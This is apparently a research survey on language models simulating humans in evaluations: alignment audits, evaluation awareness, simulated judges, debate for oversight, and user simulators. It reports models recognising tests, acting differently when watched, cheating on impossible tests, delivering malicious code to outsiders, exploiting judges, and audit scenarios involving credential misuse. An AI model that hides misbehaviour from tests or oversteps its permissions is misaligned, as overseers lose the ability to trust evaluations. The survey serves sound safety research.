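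*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examines 576 simulations in which language models act as a group of people. The researchers showed six advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions for these simulations and asked what each study was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 95% of cases for bargaining games such as the dictator game. In an earlier round, older models answered correctly in 50.8% of cases. The paper concludes that the problem of models recognizing the study grows as models improve, but the earlier round covered only 39 papers, and a different mix of experiments could explain part of the rise.

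A simulator that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge while playing its part. One of the paper's reproductions tests this more directly. The psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory predicts that people prefer consistent relationships, so that two friends share their enemies. In the original simulation, the prompt listed who was friends with whom and asked each agent to update its relationships. In the end, 60.7% of the groups were balanced by the theory's definition. The agents often named Heider's theory in their reasoning.

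When the agents had to work out the relationships from a group discussion, the balanced share fell to 34.4%. An agent with two friends who disliked each other typically mentioned the tension and kept both friends.

The new version did more than hide the theory. Replacing the list with a discussion made almost no difference by itself. Giving the agents more varied personas lowered the balanced share by 14 percentage points, and hiding the theory lowered it by 26. The paper describes these changes as incremental, so the 26 points may include the 14 from the personas, which would leave only about 12 for hiding the theory. No human groups took part, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more realistic. But the experiment suggests that a simulator can produce a theory's prediction because the prompt revealed the theory.

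Some prompts tell simulated people outright how to behave, so they don't have to guess what is expected. In one simulation of fake news, the prompt told agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that the agents should do the same. Deleting this instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the false story from 56% to 33%. Evaluators can also make the mistake of prompting for the behavior they want to measure. An evaluator can tell a simulated patient to seek validation for a delusion if she wants to measure the chatbot's replies, but not if she wants to measure whether the delusion grows.

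Telling the simulator about the experiment can make its predictions more accurate. When Gui and Toubia explained the experiment in the prompt, the error in purchase predictions fell by between 1% and more than 60% across a series of GPT models.

The two findings are easier to reconcile given what each prompt revealed. Gui and Toubia told the model that the price was random, but not how customers should respond to it. An evaluator can likewise say that she assigned the chatbots at random and leave out what she expects to find.

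Still, people do buy less when prices rise, so a model that only repeated the textbook would have done well on this test. The risk is greater when people don't behave as the textbook predicts.

An evaluator could easily try De Quidt and colleagues' bracketing method on simulated users. She would tell one group that she expects users to accept the chatbot's advice and another that she expects them to reject it. If the two groups' answers differed much more than real people's do, she would know that even a slight hint in her ordinary prompt could distort the result.

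### Audits in which one model plays everyone else

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It worries alignment researchers because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all and cause harm afterwards. The problem is especially serious in automated audits, where another language model invents the user and everything else the tested model encounters.

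The best-known tool for such audits is Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The evaluator gives an "auditor" model a description of a scenario. For example, a programmer might want help with a failing software test and forbid changing the test, when no honest fix can make it pass. The auditor then writes the tested model's standing instructions, defines its tools and writes the programmer's messages. If the tested model opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents. If one approach isn't working, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript for misbehavior, such as secretly editing the test.

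The auditor has a harder job than a simulated customer in τ-bench. It has to keep an entire invented computer consistent while writing like a tired programmer, whereas in τ-bench an ordinary program runs the database.

### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure how easily a model can tell an audit from real use. They show a judge model one transcript of each kind and ask which is more realistic:

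realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic / all pairs.

A rate of 50% means that the judge can't tell them apart. Standard Petri audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.6%, so the judge rated the audit as less realistic about 95% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate to 32.8%.

The judge's reasons included transcripts that were "too clean", unrealistic users, artificial pressure and contradictory tool results. The real materials made the first three complaints less common, but complaints about contradictory tool results became slightly more common, probably because a complicated environment is harder to keep track of.

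Real examples improved the simulated user's own writing much less. In a set of sycophancy audits, Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor many opening messages from WildChat users in unusual or vulnerable situations. When the judge compared only the opening messages of audits and real conversations, the win rate did not improve substantially. Better software won't help an evaluation that consists entirely of conversation if the simulated user still sounds artificial.

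The win rate also depends on which real transcripts the judge sees. If they are all harmless coding sessions, the judge can identify the audit by its suspicious scenario. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore includes 10 sessions with misbehavior among its 30 real ones. Even real conversations can look fake, since Sonnet 4.5 tended to rate harmful WildChat requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions.

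Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, have the tested model help to improve the disguise:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the tested model explains what makes the draft look like part of a test.
3. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks whichever version looks more like real use.
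4. The auditor and the copy repeat the last two steps once.
5. They do all this for four separate drafts, and the copy chooses the best in a knockout.

| Tested model | Win rate with standard Petri | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Each model also judged its own audits, so a low rate may reflect a sharper judge rather than a clumsier audit. In a related experiment, the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the standard audits above real conversations 66% of the time.

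Making audits more realistic also changed what they tested, because the scenarios became more gradual and less obviously harmful. Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more in these audits, often by going along with harm hidden in routine work. It may have been less suspicious of a test, or the harm may have been easier to overlook. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, partly because the realistic audits rarely included the dramatic provocations it had responded to before.

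### Real coding sessions at the UK AI Security Institute

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separate suspicion caused by the environment, such as a made-up file, from suspicion caused by the task. They collected records of their staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarize the purpose of each session. An improved version of Petri, with tools and instructions modeled on Claude Code's, recreated the same tasks. Since the real sessions and the audits involved the same work, only the environment should have revealed which sessions were audits.

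Models that tried to pick out the audit did about as well as chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the scenarios offered an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, the models could tell them from the staff's sessions much more reliably, often citing the high stakes.

The good result on ordinary tasks may not hold for newer models. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with its original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the best single method had a win rate below 20%. The two studies used different software and transcripts, so they don't establish a trend.

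Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task doesn't necessarily invalidate a test, because the model might be just as suspicious if a real user gave it the same task. This argument requires the suspicion to occur equally often in real use. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests from WildChat, the models mentioned a possible test about 1% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of AISI's sabotage scenarios without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The requests differed in kind, but the size of the gap makes it hard to assume that models are equally suspicious in tests and in real use.

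AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. That is some evidence of good behavior, but it would be stronger if the Claude models had not been able to tell the scenarios from real work.

### Suspecting a simulation and recognizing an alignment test

Simulation awareness is a model's suspicion that the people and websites it deals with aren't real. A model can have it without realizing that anyone is testing its conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* why it can bias a result in the opposite direction from recognizing an alignment test. They placed models in simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded whether the models attacked people outside the exercise. A model that thinks these outsiders are simulated may attack because nobody can get hurt, so the test overstates how often it would attack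 real people, but a model that recognizes a test of its alignment may hold back, which makes the test understate that rate.

Suppose a model would attack in 20% of real cases. In 30 of 100 simulated runs, it believes the outsider is fake, and it attacks in 18 of them. In another 30, it recognizes an alignment test and never attacks. In the remaining 40, it suspects nothing and attacks in 8. The evaluator sees an attack rate of 26%, because the first group has 12 more attacks than a 20% rate would produce and the second has 6 fewer.

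In the actual runs, GPT-6 Astra stated 89% of the time that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 32% of the time. It might attack less often on the real internet. Claude Opus 5.5 made no such attempts, but it and other recent Claude models were much more likely than the earlier Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

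An evaluator also shouldn't dismiss an attack because the model called its target simulated. A model that attacks whenever it believes nobody is real will sometimes be wrong and attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement that found simulation awareness in 0.76% of real internal traffic.

### Whether silence means unawareness

Evaluators usually measure awareness by searching the model's reasoning and replies for statements that it may be in a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the task was for, it said an alignment test in 45% of its answers.

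Ahlqvist and colleagues treat a model's unprompted statements that it is being tested as a lower bound on awareness, and its ability to spot a test when asked as probably close to an upper bound. The true rate for Mythos 5 could then be anywhere between 2% and 45%, a range too wide to be very useful. The higher figure may be too high because the question can suggest an idea that played no part in the model's earlier decisions.

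GPT-5.5 shows how far apart the two measures can be. In standard Petri audits, it almost never mentioned being tested, yet it ranked the audits above real conversations only 1% of the time. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but could often recognize them without saying so, according to Anthropic's safety document for the model, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Evaluators also sometimes can't see enough of the reasoning, as when AISI recorded no statements of awareness from GPT-5 but had no access to its full reasoning.

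When developers have worked to reduce stated awareness, a drop in it is even weaker evidence that models suspect tests less often. Anthropic revised Petri's scenarios by hand until models mentioned tests less often. It expected unstated awareness to fall too, but acknowledged that it had no concrete evidence of how much. An auditor that starts again whenever the model mentions a test creates the same problem, because it selects conversations in which the model doesn't mention a test, whether or not the model suspects one.

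The win rate can also rise while stated awareness stays about the same. This happened when Ahlqvist and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 inside the actual Claude Code software, where its win rate in coding audits rose from 9% to 21%.

Awareness of a test biases a result only if it changes what the model does. In Kissane and colleagues' audits, Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible tests about as often when the audit was more realistic, although 50 audits per condition may be too few to detect a modest difference. A change in behavior also doesn't prove awareness. The chatbots in *PRISM-X* were more sycophantic with simulated users than with people, but the simulated users' own flattery might explain this. OpenAI's alternative of replaying real conversations, which Ahlqvist and colleagues cite, brings stated awareness close to the rate in ordinary use, but it leaves the same doubt about unstated awareness.

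## Simulated judges in preference training and oversight experiments

The simulated humans described so far mostly talk to the tested model, but developers also use simulated judges to test and train models. In preference training, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If a simulated judge makes the choices instead, the chatbot learns to write answers that the judge would pick, which may differ from the ones people would pick.

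### AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated the whole process of training models on human preferences so that researchers could test training methods cheaply and repeat only the promising ones with human feedback. A thousand simulated comparisons cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

AlpacaFarm uses 13 simulated annotators that combine several OpenAI models with different prompts and examples. For training, it also reverses a random quarter of their verdicts. An annotator that agrees with people 65% of the time then agrees only 57.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35). But random reversals favor neither answer, so the better-liked answer still wins over many comparisons.

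The noise was meant to reproduce a problem that occurs with real annotators. People disagree with each other and with themselves, so a reward model trained on their choices predicts their preferences imperfectly. If training continues for too long, the chatbot learns answers that score well because of the reward model's errors, and its reward keeps rising while people like its answers less. This is called over-optimization. It appeared with human feedback and with the 13 noisy simulated annotators, but not with a single GPT-4 prompt that gave consistent verdicts. A researcher using that prompt would have concluded that training could safely go on much longer. Measuring agreement with people would not have exposed the problem, because the single prompt agreed with them about as often as the simulated pool did before noise was added.

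To test the simulation, Dubois and colleagues trained models with simulated feedback and had simulated judges rank them, then did the same with human feedback and human judges. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without existing models such as GPT-4, which they had evaluated but not trained. However, the models differed widely in quality. People preferred the weakest to a fixed reference model 6.5% of the time and the strongest 69.8% of the time. The rankings disagreed on the order of two pairs of models, and in both pairs the win rates with human judges were less than four percentage points apart. A researcher improving an existing method usually faces differences of about that size.

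The ranking of methods carried over to real people better than the trained models did. According to the simulated judges, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, raised the starting model's win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. But when people judged a model trained with PPO on the noisy simulated feedback, it won 43% of comparisons, no better than the starting model's 44%. With PPO training on feedback from the consistent GPT-4 prompt, the win rate was 50%, and with human feedback it was 55%. The noisy simulation best reproduced how training goes wrong, but it produced a worse chatbot than the consistent prompt did. Dubois and colleagues say they built it to compare methods, not to train a good model.

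### Agreement and the human ceiling

People often disagree about which answer is better, so a simulated judge can't match all of them. The usual benchmark is how often people agree with each other. In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated judges matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person did so 66% of the time. Newer studies often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

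κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behavior, pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of labels. They would agree on about 54% by chance, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.889 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.76. Two other studies from 2026 report similar comparisons. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* concerns whether two database entries describe the same thing, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* has judges score a model's scientific work.

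| Study | κ between people | κ between the simulated judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *Entity Alignment* | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| *Scientific Laws*, memorization | 0.62–0.88 | 0.77 |
| *Scientific Laws*, validity | 0.82–0.91 | 0.82 |
| *Scientific Laws*, structure | 0.74–0.90 | 0.84 |

Simulated judges come close to people on these tasks, but the last four rows slightly overstate how close. They compare the simulated judge with a consensus of several people, but compare people only with each other. A consensus is easier to agree with because individual errors cancel out. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) shows the size of this advantage for ratings of political stance. Individual people's ratings correlated at 0.77 and individual models' at 0.79, but the median of three people's ratings correlated at 0.85 with the median of three models' ratings.

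High overall agreement can also come mostly from easy cases. The annotators in the entity alignment study gave matching entries an average score of 9.8 and non-matching ones about 1.9, a difference that any competent judge will notice. Within the matching entries, the correlation between people and simulated judges fell to between 0.23 and 0.41 when the prompt revealed the correct label. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because scores that are all near the top leave little to correlate. But preference training often needs this kind of fine distinction, between two answers that are both acceptable. (In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o likewise ranked the chatbots almost as people did overall but picked out only 40% of individual favorites.)

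Agreement also depends on which people the evaluator asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one simulated judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the simulated judge did. A developer who reports "agreement with humans" without naming the panel could be reporting either result.

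Using several simulated judges helps less than one might hope, because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, in this case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a panel of nine at only 2.0 to 2.4. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. So if simulated customers on τ-bench share a tendency to rate agents too generously,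 averaging more of them won't remove it.

### Debate and consultancy

Preference training assumes that people can recognize a good answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. One proposed solution is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending it.

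Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) intended this setup as a worst case of preference training, in which a model argues persuasively for something false and the person can't tell.

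In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael and colleagues (2023), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had the full text and could quote short passages. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions, with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views of COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease.

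Carro, Mester and colleagues reported the newest trial with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in all four studies.

| Study | Judge | Without help, or before it | Consultancy | Debate |
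|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | People | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61 (consultancy), 63 (debate) | 60 | 70 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51 (consultancy), 41 (debate) | 49 | 58 |
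| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 (consultancy), 85 (debate) | 77 | 79 |

Khan and colleagues offer the most favorable evidence for replacing human judges with models. People were more accurate than models throughout, but both were most accurate with debate, less accurate with consultancy, and least accurate with no help. Debate raised accuracy over no help by 28 points for both. The effect of consultancy carried over less well, with a gain of 18 points for people and 6 for models. The human judges were also unusually good, because the researchers had kept only 21 of 30 after a training and test phase.

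Accuracy among Carro and colleagues' human judges rose from 41% to 58% after debate, but this is weaker evidence that debate helps than it seems. Guessing would give 50%, so a debate that merely confused the judges into guessing would have raised their accuracy by 9 points. The percentages imply about 90 judges in this condition, too few to show that 58% is better than guessing. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance.

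Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only models as judges but tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Judges generally did better with debate than with consultancy. When they had to rely on the debaters for information, all but the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with debate than alone. When they could see everything the debaters could, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse.

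### The weak-judge analogy

Experiments like these rest on an analogy in which a weak model stands to a strong model as a person stands to a future AI system. To conclude that a method which helps weak models will also help people, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The weak model falls short of the strong one in the same ways that people will fall short of future systems.
2. The weak model responds to arguments as people do and makes mistakes on the same cases.
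3. The weak model's beliefs are as independent of the strong model's as a person's are.
4. The strong model argues as skillfully, and as deceptively, as a future system might.

Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues created a gap between judge and debater by hiding the story from the judge. Such a judge lacks information but can follow every argument, whereas a future system might use reasoning that no person can follow. Kenton and colleagues instead used less capable judges, which is closer to the real concern, and the benefit of debate mostly shrank or disappeared. But a weak model may reason worse than a careful adult and still have far more factual knowledge, which is why most of Carro and colleagues' model judges were right about 85% of the time or more before any debate. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about the topic, initial accuracy fell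 to about 50%. Debate then raised it by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4. These results may partly reflect how the judges weighed the instruction against their existing knowledge.

**The same mistakes.** Rahman and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, because they gave GPT-4o the same claims and debates that people had judged. The two were almost equally accurate, at 69.8% and 70.1%, but gave the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree about 58% of the time (0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302). From these figures one can work out that both were wrong in about 14% of cases:

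(29.9% + 30.2% − 32.1%) / 2 = 14.0%

GPT-4o was therefore wrong in about 47% of the cases that people got wrong, compared with the 30% expected if the errors were unrelated. The errors do overlap, but the model got more than half of those cases right. Some of the overlap probably comes from claims that are hard for anyone. To judge how good 47% is, we would also need to know how much the errors of two people judging the same debate overlap.

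Giving GPT-4o personas based on the participants' demographics and beliefs raised its accuracy as a debate judge to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with the participants fell slightly, to 66.1%.

Model and human judges also make errors for different reasons. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favored longer arguments, changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and were overconfident, while people judging debates were underconfident. In Kenton and colleagues' logic task, 11 of the 12 failures they examined came from the judge's own faulty logic, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw. Michael and colleagues' human judges more often missed a clear argument or stopped the debate after one round. A debater trained to exploit one kind of judge would not necessarily learn to exploit the other.

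*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate or come from the same developer. A weak judge may therefore share a strong debater's false belief and reject the correct side, where a person with different beliefs would not. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their Gemini judges favored debaters from the same model family. But people share misconceptions too, and models have learned many of these from human writing, so it isn't clear in advance whether simulated judges will understate or overstate how well people would judge.

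Comparisons of debate with consultancy can depend on how skilled the debaters and consultants are. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debate beat consultancy only when people did the arguing. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. Testing with consultants who are poor at deceiving therefore makes consultancy look safer than it would be with skilled ones. Khan and colleagues tried to address this by generating many arguments and selecting the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Kenton and colleagues found only a small benefit from stronger debaters.

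Choosing among drafts optimizes for winning much less strongly than training does. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that trained debaters. One improved accuracy in mathematics using a weaker model as judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The other found that training with debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback. A debater trained against a simulated judge may not also become more honest with people, since the model in *AlpacaFarm* improved with the simulated judges but not with people.

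### Comparing methods without forecasting accuracy

A defender of these experiments can accept most of these objections and still argue that the experiments show which method works better. If a weak model's errors as a judge affect every method about equally, they cancel in a comparison, and the method that works better with weak judges also works better with people. The model doesn't have to predict how often people will be right, such as 70% of the time.

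The evidence supports this defense for debate against consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with both human and model judges, and Rahman and colleagues found the same for all five types of judge they tested. But consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A developer deciding whether to use debate needs to know whether it is better than letting the judge answer alone.

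In that comparison, results for human and model judges match when the debaters hold information that the judge lacks. When the judge could in principle answer alone, model judges gain little or nothing from debate in most tests, while Carro and colleagues' human judges improved. A developer who relied on model judges might therefore reject a method that helps people, although the human evidence for debate in this setting is still too limited to be sure that this would be a mistake.

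## Simulations built from recorded human conversations

A simulated user built from a short prompt is mostly invention. Developers can replace some of that invention with recordings of what people actually typed. Three methods do this to different degrees:

| Method | What comes from real people | What a model still has to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained or profile-based simulators | Examples or a description of how people write | Every user message, or all but the first |
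| Continuation audits | A session up to a chosen point | The later user messages and tool results |
| Deployment Simulation | A conversation up to the user's latest message | Nothing in plain chat, tool results in agent tasks |

### Training a model to write like a user

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model called UserLM on the user's side of about 344,000 English WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarized what each user wanted, leaving out the details because a simulator that gets every detail in its prompt merely repeats them. UserLM then learned to write each user message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a stop marker after the assistant's last reply.

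The researchers split the data by user, so the test conversations came from people who had contributed nothing to the training. They measured how well a model predicts those people's messages with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the messages, and P is the probability the model gave each token based on the preceding text. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. On the unseen WildChat users, the larger UserLM scored 4.3 and an ordinary Llama assistant of the same size scored 21.4. On the PRISM conversations, which came from different people on a different platform, the two models scored 7.4 and 36.3. UserLM's advantage in predicting what users type therefore carries over to new people.

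Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants can make worse simulated users, so the newest assistant isn't necessarily the best choice for the role. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o usually answered, staying in the user role only 39% of the time. The weaker GPT-4o mini stayed in role 80% of the time, and UserLM 94%. But GPT-4o wrote more varied opening messages than GPT-4o mini, so the pattern isn't uniform, and the comparison covers only a few models from 2024.

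The result most relevant to evaluation comes from 65 mathematics and programming tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of it played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted the tasks, so there is no human score to compare it with. UserLM passed on less of the necessary information than the GPT-4o user did, and it often added demands of its own, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users do both, but a simulator can do them too often.

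*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulators with real people in customer service, using 483 of the human τ-bench conversations behind the User-Sim Index. The agent succeeded with 61% of the people. Its success rate with UserLM differed by 39 points and must have been about 22%, since the only other possibility is 100% and some of those conversations failed. With a Llama model that had no extra training and no persona, the success rate differed by only 21 points. The user's share of the blame for failures also differed by 54 points between UserLM and real people. One likely reason is that UserLM was trained on open-ended chats, in which few people have an order number and a fixed list of requests to pass on.

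### Profiles and the people they describe

A cheaper approach gives the simulating model a description of how a real person behaved, without changing the model itself. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 paid participants held 909 conversations with nine chatbots, either to solve a mathematics problem or to write a document. GPT-4o then wrote a profile of the person from each conversation, including how much they understood, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. It used the profile to play that person, and rated the chatbots afterwards.

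Dou and colleagues compared these ratings with people's after averaging them within 27 groups, one for each combination of chatbot and difficulty level or document type. Without profiles, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. The best profiles raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. Profiles also cut the simulated students' average message from about 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for people.

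Tutoring left little room for improvement. GPT-4o's ratings of the real tutoring conversations correlated with people's at 0.83, so even a perfect simulated student might not have done much better than 0.77. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best of ten configurations on the same conversations they used to measure the gains. In the writing task, people rated all the chatbots about equally except for two weak ones, so a simulator could get a decent correlation just by scoring those two lower.

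The bigger problem for an evaluator is that each profile came from the conversation it was supposed to reproduce. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They found 147 people outside their training data who had each held at least two conversations. A model then simulated one of those conversations from a description of the task plus one of four things:

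- no description of the user's behavior,
- a description drawn from a stranger's conversation,
- a description drawn from another conversation by the same person,
- a description drawn from the target conversation itself.

Even a description drawn from a stranger's conversation made the simulation considerably more like the real conversation. A description drawn from the same person's other conversation helped only a little more, and one drawn from the target conversation itself did much better than either. So most of a profile's benefit in a new conversation comes from general information about how people write, and little comes from information about the individual. This agrees with *PRISM-X*, in which simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of four chatbots but not individual preferences.

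*RealUserSim* (2026) uses a larger set of profiles, 7,275 in all, drawn from WildChat. In a test on 600 conversations, with controls against leaking the answers, these profiles raised the rate at which simulated users matched real ones on five aspects of behavior from 24.2% to 45.3%. Agents on τ-bench did about 3% worse with these simulated users than with the usual cooperative ones. The paper also reports that models exaggerate instructions about behavior, and do so in very different ways from one another, which may explain why hand-written persona prompts backfire.

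In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) combined profiles with training. They rewarded a model for matching a person's stance, emotions and goals, because a model that only imitates wording can copy someone's emojis and still take the opposite side. Across six collections of comments, reviews, emails and chats, HumanLM scored an average of 16.3% higher than the best alternative. On the chats, which are closest to a chatbot evaluation, it scored only 4.3% higher, with 6.08 out of 100 against 5.83. The chats also didn't test HumanLM on new people, since it was trained on the earlier turns of each conversation and tested on the later ones.

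In the better test of HumanLM on new people, 111 participants answered a few questions about themselves and wrote a reply to a Reddit post. Each participant then compared three simulated replies with their own. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar 41.4% of the time, and the other two models' replies 30.6% and 27.9%. This is a real improvement for people the model had never seen, although one comment is much easier to simulate than ten turns with a chatbot.

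### More human, but no better at predicting success

Kantharuban and Mueller measured how human the simulated users seemed and how well they reproduced the agent's success rate, and one often improved without the other. Adding profiles from *RealUserSim* to Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite made its messages somewhat harder to tell from people's, but the error in the success rate grew from 21 to 32 points. Adding them to GPT-5.4 Mini made its messages much more human, but the error hardly changed, from 9 to 11 points.

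The paper's own method, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into instructions and adds examples from similar conversations. It cut Gemini's error to 12 points and left GPT-5.4 Mini's at 9. But with the small Llama model it was off by 35 points, clearly worse than using no persona. An evaluator can't tell from the profile method alone whether it will help, because that also depends on the model given the profile.

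Scores for simulator quality may not reveal that a simulator is faulty. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, such as telling it to approve faulty work, giving it the wrong goal, or having it favor one agent over the others. They then checked whether the broken versions scored lower on four published sets of quality measures, adapted to their tasks. Two sets, including the one from *SimulatorArena*, detected six of the ten faults, another detected five, and the measures behind the User-Sim Index detected none. None of the four sets detected the simulator that favored one agent, even though this fault changed the agents' ranking.

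Zhou, Hsu and colleagues proposed new measures that detected all ten failures, but this is limited evidence that the measures work because the team had designed them with these failures in mind. They also used the measures to compare six simulators on 351 real work sessions. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* was best at ranking the agents, while one of the team's own profile-based simulators most resembled the real users.

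### Picking up where a real session stopped

An evaluator can keep the first part of a real conversation and let a model write only what follows, instead of describing a real user to a model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Sean Lim and Clement Neo did this with 100 public records of people programming with AI agents to find out how often agents exceed what the user asked for.

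A language model looks for a point in the session where a chosen scenario would fit naturally. An auditor model reads everything before that point, then writes the programmer's next messages and the results of the agent's tools for up to three exchanges. A judge scores only what the agent did after that point, so earlier misbehavior in the real session doesn't count against it.

In one scenario, the agent's credential fails when it tries to submit code, and a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file. In another, the agent needs to edit a write-protected file. In the third, the programmer only asks questions, such as why some code is slow, and the agent should not change the code. Three agents each went through all three scenarios in all 100 sessions, for 900 audits.

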